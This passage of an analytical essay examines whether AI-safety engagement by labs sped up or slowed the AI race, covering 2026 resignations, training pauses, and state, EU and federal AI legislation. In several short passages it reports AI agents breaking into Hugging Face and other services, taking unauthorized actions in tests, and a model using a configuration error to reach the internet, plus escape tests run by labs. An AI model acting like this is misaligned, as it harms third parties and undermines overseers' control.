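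Concern about catastrophe had clearly become respectable inside the labs, but the petition demanded much less of employers than the 2024 letter had. It didn't call on the labs to slow down, and no signer promised to quit if they carried on. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed it, so it can hardly count as staff forcing their bosses to listen.

Some signers wanted more. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down.

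### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Safety staff kept leaving in 2026. In February, researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within about a week of each other, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). In July, OpenAI announced that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

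Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 got by far the most attention of any departure. He announced it that evening in California, so some accounts date it to September 9. The post had reached more than 100 million people by the next day, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* called Coxon one of Anthropic's leading researchers, which overstates his position. He was 27 and had worked there for only four months, after a longer period at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wasn't on a safety team.

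Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and he thought its staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to go, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincerely alarmed about where the race is heading,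 but not that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

Two senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

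On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his call for pacing, and the heads of three rival labs endorsed it the same day. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). This doesn't prove that the resignation caused the call. Amodei had signed the employees' petition in July, the same month OpenAI disclosed the attack by its agents that he says helped change his mind. Coxon may have affected the timing of Amodei's call more than his views.

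### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

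Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him any details of what he had done wrong. OpenAI hasn't published any details either, so outsiders can't tell whether he was careless with confidential information or too frank with an evaluator.

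The three fired safety researchers warned that their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues, as Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI was justified. They could also make colleagues warier of the outside assessors OpenAI announced five weeks later.

### Who leaves and who speaks

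Public resignations are a poor sample of what insiders think. People who leave in protest often explain why, while those who leave for a better job or to rest usually don't. Those who stay may keep quiet out of loyalty, because of confidentiality agreements, or because some of their shares haven't vested. They may also stay because they think the critics are wrong. Hubinger and Marks show that staff can speak bluntly and keep their jobs, at least at Anthropic, but two people are too few to represent thousands of staff.

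The number of safety researchers who leave a lab is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 safety researchers quit in a year. If 5% of its other staff also quit, something is probably driving safety researchers out, but if 20% did, safety researchers are leaving at the lab's normal rate. The labs have also grown enormously, so the number of departures would rise even if the rate stayed the same.

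The best public figures on safety staff departures are rough. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half, most of it within months. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that about a third of OpenAI's hires left within two years. If both figures are right, safety staff left much faster than their colleagues in 2024. But Kokotajlo was counting from memory as a critic of the company, and some turnover is normal after a company closes a team. The labs don't seem to publish turnover rates by team, although they could easily do so without revealing secrets.

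Where departing staff go also matters. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever founded his own AI lab. A reformer can count moves like Leike's as part of the race to the top, but an abolitionist would object that these researchers are still helping a company build frontier AI.

### Two readings of a resignation

Leike's departure looks like evidence that insiders had little power. He led a prominent team and argued with OpenAI's leaders for months, but he still couldn't get the chips the company had publicly promised. A junior researcher has little reason to expect to do better.

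The other reading is that the ability to leave gives safety staff power. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the people making them can credibly threaten to leave. When such a threat works, nobody resigns, so public departures are mostly cases in which persuasion failed. Counting departures could therefore understate insiders' influence.

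This is a fair point, but it can't establish that the influence exists. Reformers need examples of a lab changing course because its safety staff might otherwise have left, and such examples are hard to find in public. After the resignations of May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement terms and set up a new safety committee, but it didn't restore the superalignment team or its computing power. Those concessions are real, but they are the kind we would expect from a lab if the absorption prediction were correct.

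The clearest case of staff succeeding by threatening to leave is still the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI. It worked because almost the whole company joined and Microsoft was ready to hire them all. More than 1,300 employees signed the 2026 petition, but they worked at several different labs and did not threaten to leave.

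## Whether engagement slowed the race or sped it up

The employees who petitioned Washington in 2026 wanted help slowing the AI industry. People worried about AI risk had helped start that industry, some by funding the first labs and others by showing how to build models like GPT-3. Reformers can point to times when a lab gave up speed or revenue for safety, though most of these were in 2026.

### Early money and introductions

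Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the lab's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has also funded much work on AI risk, bought a stake of about 1%. Few other investors took human-level AI seriously at the time.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI has put total donations to its nonprofit at about $130 million, so nearly a quarter came from this grant. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

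Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over OpenAI, which it expected to become important, and it had a little for some years. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it. Toner lost her seat after helping to fire Altman in 2023.

Remmelt Ellen, a longtime organizer of the training program AI Safety Camp, thinks the grant kept OpenAI going after Elon Musk, its biggest backer, left in 2018. He also thinks it reassured safety researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was far larger, but by then OpenAI had results to show.

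At first, Anthropic depended even more on such backers. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million of a $580 million round in exchange for non-voting shares. Amazon later invested $8 billion, but only after Anthropic had a product.

### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI before he led its work on large language models, and he saw the two as connected. According to Karen Hao's history of the company, *Empire of AI* (2025), he wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and correct its answers. His colleague Alec Radford had recently built the first GPT. Together they scaled it up into GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion.

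Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Some of his colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. By Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, which would give the company a lead. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Amodei had a lot of influence over how fast the company built the model, but much less over how soon it was sold.

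The large models also attracted money. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft over its first investment in OpenAI, and Hao reports that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 won him over.

In January 2020 Amodei and nine colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Four of the ten later co-founded Anthropic. The paper found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. If developers choose the best model size for the computing power they have, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%.

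Ten times the computing power gave only an 11% cut, but the pattern held over a huge range of model sizes, so a company could estimate what a bigger model would achieve before paying for it. That made it easier to justify spending enormous sums on chips, at OpenAI and elsewhere.

### Training from human feedback

Safety researchers also developed the technique that turned these models into popular products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of a model's outputs and pick the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the first. Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without writing down a definition of a good one.

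The researchers wanted a way to make AI pursue goals that people can recognize but can't specify. Their method also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used the method for ChatGPT.

Christiano defended the research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He thought developers could get most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good examples, and that others would have worked out feedback training as it became more valuable. More generally, he expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of the progress in capabilities, because there were few of them and they weren't trying to speed it up. He added that avoiding feedback training might have led people to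 underestimate AI for longer, then rush to catch up.

Christiano's point about other developers is fairly convincing, since DeepMind's researchers could have continued the work without OpenAI. But if someone else would soon have invented the technique, its safety benefits would also have arrived soon anyway. Defenders who dismiss the acceleration for this reason can't take full credit for those benefits.

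### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

In 2025 Ellen argued from this history that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". In his view, they repeatedly chose projects that sped up AI, first scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then leaving to found a competitor, and justified these projects with flawed arguments about safety.

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it didn't want to advance the rate of AI capability progress. The next month, TechCrunch reported that the company was telling investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best available. In October 2024, Anthropic released an early AI agent that could operate a computer, ahead of its main rivals. Ellen doesn't consider any of Anthropic's early products a major advance, but he thinks they show the company competing on capability. Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's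 attitude to such work changed supports this view.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. Ellen also thinks that scaling GPT and founding Anthropic each sped up AI so much that nothing the founders did later could make up for it.

He acknowledges that his case is one-sided, and his estimate of the time is a guess. His conclusion also depends on his belief that nobody will be able to keep highly autonomous AI under control. If he is right, safety research at the labs is worth almost nothing and any acceleration only does harm. Someone who expects researchers to solve the problem by studying advanced models could accept his whole account of events and still think Anthropic was worth founding.

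Some defenders think it was good that GPT-3 came early, because waiting would have built up an overhang of chips. Ngo distrusts this argument, but Christiano thought in hindsight that the effect was real. He guessed that avoiding the overhang did more good than all the extra safety work that slower AI progress would have allowed.

Ellen replies that using more chips leads manufacturers to produce more. Faster AI progress might then leave the world with more chips than it would otherwise have had.

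### How close the competitors were

Other developers had the skill to build models like these. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but two graduate students built a copy for about $50,000 before OpenAI released it. In February 2020, before OpenAI published GPT-3, Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was ten times larger, but other developers were already scaling up their models.

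They were less willing to pay for that step. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, urged his division to build very large models, but its leaders didn't do so until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta also asked for more resources and didn't get them. But GPT-3 helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI's safety team in 2019, had already circulated a memo arguing for that approach.

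Hao also argues that Chinese investors wouldn't have funded such an uncertain project before ChatGPT proved it could make money. That seems too strong, because Huawei published a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021. Still, Huawei had GPT-3 to imitate, which had come out 11 months earlier.

The reply that others were close behind is therefore right about the ability of OpenAI's competitors to build a GPT-3, but much weaker about their motivation to do so. Most of them waited until someone else had shown that it was worth the money.

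### What labs gave up

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that its models were no longer as far ahead of what the public could use. Anthropic probably gave up a good chance to release the first hugely popular chatbot, but its restraint delayed the boom by about half a year at most.

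Anthropic also risked revenue in its dispute with the Pentagon, with which it had a contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic's refusal was a sacrifice, but it didn't slow the development of AI.

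Labs interrupted training several times later that year:

| | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | An attack by its agents, and signs that a new model was dangerous |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorized actions by its agents |
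| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got onto the internet |
| **Anthropic, from November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) reported, four other services. OpenAI confirmed the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It said it was also slowing down because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. Reformers can fairly cite this as a case where a safety framework helped slow a lab down.

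OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring, which continues after the pause, also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company prioritized safety research when it moved paused work to more secure systems.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a role reversal. But two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training after its agents took unauthorized actions in tests. That pause began in late July and lasted several weeks, so it was probably still in effect when Anthropic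 said it wouldn't need one.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios, each team had to meet security targets before returning to its previous work. By September the company had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, though some of the riskiest kind remained paused pending review or better monitoring.

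Some people in the industry credited the employees' petition for these pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Roon, an X account widely believed to belong to an OpenAI researcher, calling the pauses a possible "success story" for the petition. Roon also wanted labs to act before the next loss of control instead of after it. The incidents are a simpler explanation for the pauses, and both companies cited them, though the timing also fits the petition.

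OpenAI's second pause fits the same pattern. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company halted training while it strengthened its defenses. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the halt lasted 11 days. Before resuming on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

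Anthropic's November delay comes closer to what Roon asked for. The company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before it began pretraining. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that he may extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January. He announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a company has strong reason to reassure its new shareholders about the next product.

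These cases count against the absorption prediction, because the companies lost time in a close race. But most of them followed an embarrassing failure, and the labs decided for themselves when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

### Why six weeks became two or three days

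The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This may seem surprisingly short, since a six-week delay to the next model might be expected to delay everything after it by six weeks too.

Lifland notes that Anthropic is delaying a training run without stopping its research. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on existing models and apply what they learn to the run that starts in January. They lose only the extra help a new model would have given them during those weeks.

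That loss could be small. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the new model would make research 6% faster than it is with the current one. Getting the model 42 days late would then set research back by 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The loss would be much larger if the new model were a huge improvement, or if researchers couldn't do useful work without it. Lifland thinks his group's figure is a slight underestimate.

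In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to study waiting periods and found a similar effect. A lab that has to wait before using a new model for research continues with the best one it already uses, which is only slightly worse. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

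The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

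All these estimates measure only time. Anthropic mainly wanted its delay to prevent theft and improve one model's alignment, and it could achieve both without slowing the field. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. This shift could matter more than the delay, depending on how many researchers moved and for how long.

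Amodei and the forecasters can therefore both be right about the six weeks. The delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead but barely change when the world gets dangerous AI, partly because Anthropic's rivals keep working.

### Four statements in nine hours

On the morning of September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, warning that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz records that other lab chiefs responded the same day. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour after the essay appeared that "Dario is right". Early that afternoon, Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

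None of the three announced a slowdown at his own lab that day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Anthropic has done the most to answer Sacks. Since September, it has given METR's staff employee-like access, paused the general release of new frontier models, delayed its training run and begun the 14-day wait.

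OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its September halt came about a week after Altman's statement, but a security failure forced it. OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors, but has given them less access than Altman promised. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI echoed Anthropic's calls for guardrails. By deciding not to go public this year, OpenAI has at least postponed one source of pressure to grow.

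Google and Musk's SpaceX have mostly made promises. Both signed the White House accord later in September and accepted its December deadlines. Neither seems to have announced a pause or a delayed training run since their leaders endorsed pacing. Amodei's example may still influence them, but in the first 12 weeks the race to the top led to much more agreement than actual slowing.

Amodei also limited how much of a slowdown he would support. He wrote in September that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China. In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

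### The growth in chips

Sales of AI chips are a rough measure of the wider race, because every lab needs the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it rises by about 11% during a six-week delay. Total capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026).

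Chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. The slowdown shouldn't be credited to safety engagement, because sixfold growth is very hard to sustain as sales get larger. The surge came just after ChatGPT's release, which supports Ellen's point that faster AI progress leads to more chips.

Restraint has slowed AI so little that even a modest speedup from engagement would outweigh it. Holding back the first Claude delayed the race by about half a year at most, and the interruptions of 2026 lasted weeks. If people worried about AI risk brought the boom forward by even a year, they have sped up the race overall. A year is plausible given how long Google and Meta hesitated, though Ellen's estimate of several years may be too high.

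Reformers can accept that engagement sped up the race and still defend the labs, because slowing AI down was never their main promise. Amodei says that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks the safer methods and better rules Anthropic encourages are worth more than the time lost.

Epoch's data end in mid-2026, before the four statements. Labs also arrange much of their computing power well in advance, and Anthropic's deals are worth $500 billion. If pacing leads the labs to buy fewer chips, the drop won't appear in sales for some time.

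## Whether engagement helped or hindered binding law

Labs have done little to slow the race on their own, but they could still have helped governments write rules that bind every lab. Hubinger and Karnofsky both hoped the early safety frameworks would lead to such rules. Laws on disclosure did follow, but no American law yet requires a lab to hold back a dangerous model. Two state legislatures passed bills that would have required this.

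### Three laws that resemble lab policies

According to Williams and Freund, lab frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The resemblance is clearest in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a kind of document the leading labs had already published. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests its models, applies safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside assessors. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow SB 53 closely, which they did in early 2026. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass both laws and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315.

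The labs influenced EU rules later in the process, through the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Lab frameworks can't have supplied the Act's basic design, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published its first policy. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code. Its safety chapter calls for risk tiers, a safety margin and conditions for going ahead with a model, and Anthropic's first policy had versions of all three.

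OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What SB 53 left out of Anthropic's policy

SB 53's rules on frameworks are very close to the policy Anthropic had when the law passed, except at the point where a company has to decide whether to go ahead:

| | Anthropic's policy in 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
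| **Thresholds** | Anthropic names dangerous capabilities and tests for them | The company explains how it sets and tests its own thresholds |
| **Safeguards** | Crossing a threshold triggers a stricter standard | The company explains how it applies safeguards |
| **Going ahead** | Anthropic stops training or release if required safeguards aren't ready | The company explains how it reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
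| **Changes** | Anthropic publishes them | The company publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| **Breaking the policy** | Public criticism | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

California's power to fine a company for breaking its own safety framework is a real gain for reformers. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it explains why. The fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

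Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. California apparently does not enforce the RSP, which contained the company's most ambitious promises.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

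### Duties and penalties

| | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Disclosure** | Public framework and model reports; regular summaries of internal risks to the state | Public framework and model reports | Framework and model reports to the regulator |
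| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Duty to hold back a model** | None | None | Under the code, go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

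For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% would be $300 million. In California the same company would risk at most $1 million per violation, far less than it could make by releasing a major model a month early. SB 53 might still work through embarrassment or lawsuits, and it protects employees who report dangers, but the fine alone wouldn't deter a company determined to race.

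The EU code is the nearest thing to a legal duty to pause, and it complicates the abolitionists' argument. Anthropic signed it seven months before removing the pause commitment from its own policy, so a version of that commitment still applied in Europe afterward. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. The code is also formally voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, although the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

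### The defeat of SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted a much stronger law than SB 53. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

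OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate these risks and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if legislators changed it. It particularly objected to letting the state penalize companies before they had caused any harm, and to creating an agency to oversee them.

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August. The amended bill dropped the agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. It also limited the attorney general's power to seek damages before a disaster, though the state could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The amended bill still banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

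Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the bill, and more than 100 current and former lab employees urged Newsom to sign it. Both houses passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that its requirements didn't depend on whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

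Engagement both helped and hindered the bill. Lab employees gave it credibility, and Anthropic's changes may have won it votes. But Anthropic also used its reputation as the careful lab to get weaker enforcement, and then gave the bill only a lukewarm endorsement. OpenAI, whose founders had also worried about safety, lobbied against it.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report that recommended transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. An earlier version also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

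RAISE lost more on the way to becoming law. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups lobbied Hochul against it, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized the size of the fines. The amended law drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the deal.

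### Money and lobbying

OpenAI has repeatedly offered voluntary cooperation as a substitute for rules. In March 2025 it proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. That August it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or an agreement with CAISI, the federal testing center. OpenAI was using voluntary agreements, which reformers had hoped would lead to laws, to argue against additional ones. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

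Anthropic opposed a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying that year, while Meta spent more than $26 million.

Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules to replace state ones, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

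Andreessen Horowitz would probably have fought AI regulation even if nobody had ever founded a lab out of concern about safety. Brockman's money is harder to separate from engagement, because he co-founded OpenAI and its success made him rich enough to donate on this scale. Anthropic's $20 million also came out of engagement, so engagement helped fund both sides, but Leading the Future alone raised more than six times as much as Anthropic gave.

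### The bill the Senate blocked

Congress has not passed any comparable law. On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked the request by objecting (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's terms. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

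The 45 days would have given testers more time than they often get now. But a review before public release doesn't stop a lab from using the model internally to develop the next one, so by itself it would do little to slow AI research.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". His talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a different bill had stalled, Everett and Gold reported the same day in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). For that bill, senators had considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) calls this a "duty of care"). The bill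 would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Six companies signed the White House accord the same day. As he left the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and promised no legislation. Roll Call noted that the accord left open whether its steps could later become law. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would really regulate themselves.

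The accord gave Johnson a convenient answer to calls for regulation. It probably didn't defeat Warner's bill, because Cruz and the Trump administration had spent two years trying to override state laws and warning that regulation would help China.

Other bills propose much larger penalties than SB 53 imposes. A bill Warner introduced earlier would give the National Security Agency access to models 21 days before release and fine violators at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A 2025 bill from Republican Josh Hawley would require federal testing and set the minimum fine at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

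In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late July, Obernolte had a bill called the FRONTIER Act that would require labs to host embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht notes that OpenAI supports the bill. In a statement quoted on ArcaMax, NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, supported the representatives' general effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime".

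### What Hassabis and Amodei propose

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded American standards body that would test frontier models before release for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. He modeled it partly on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

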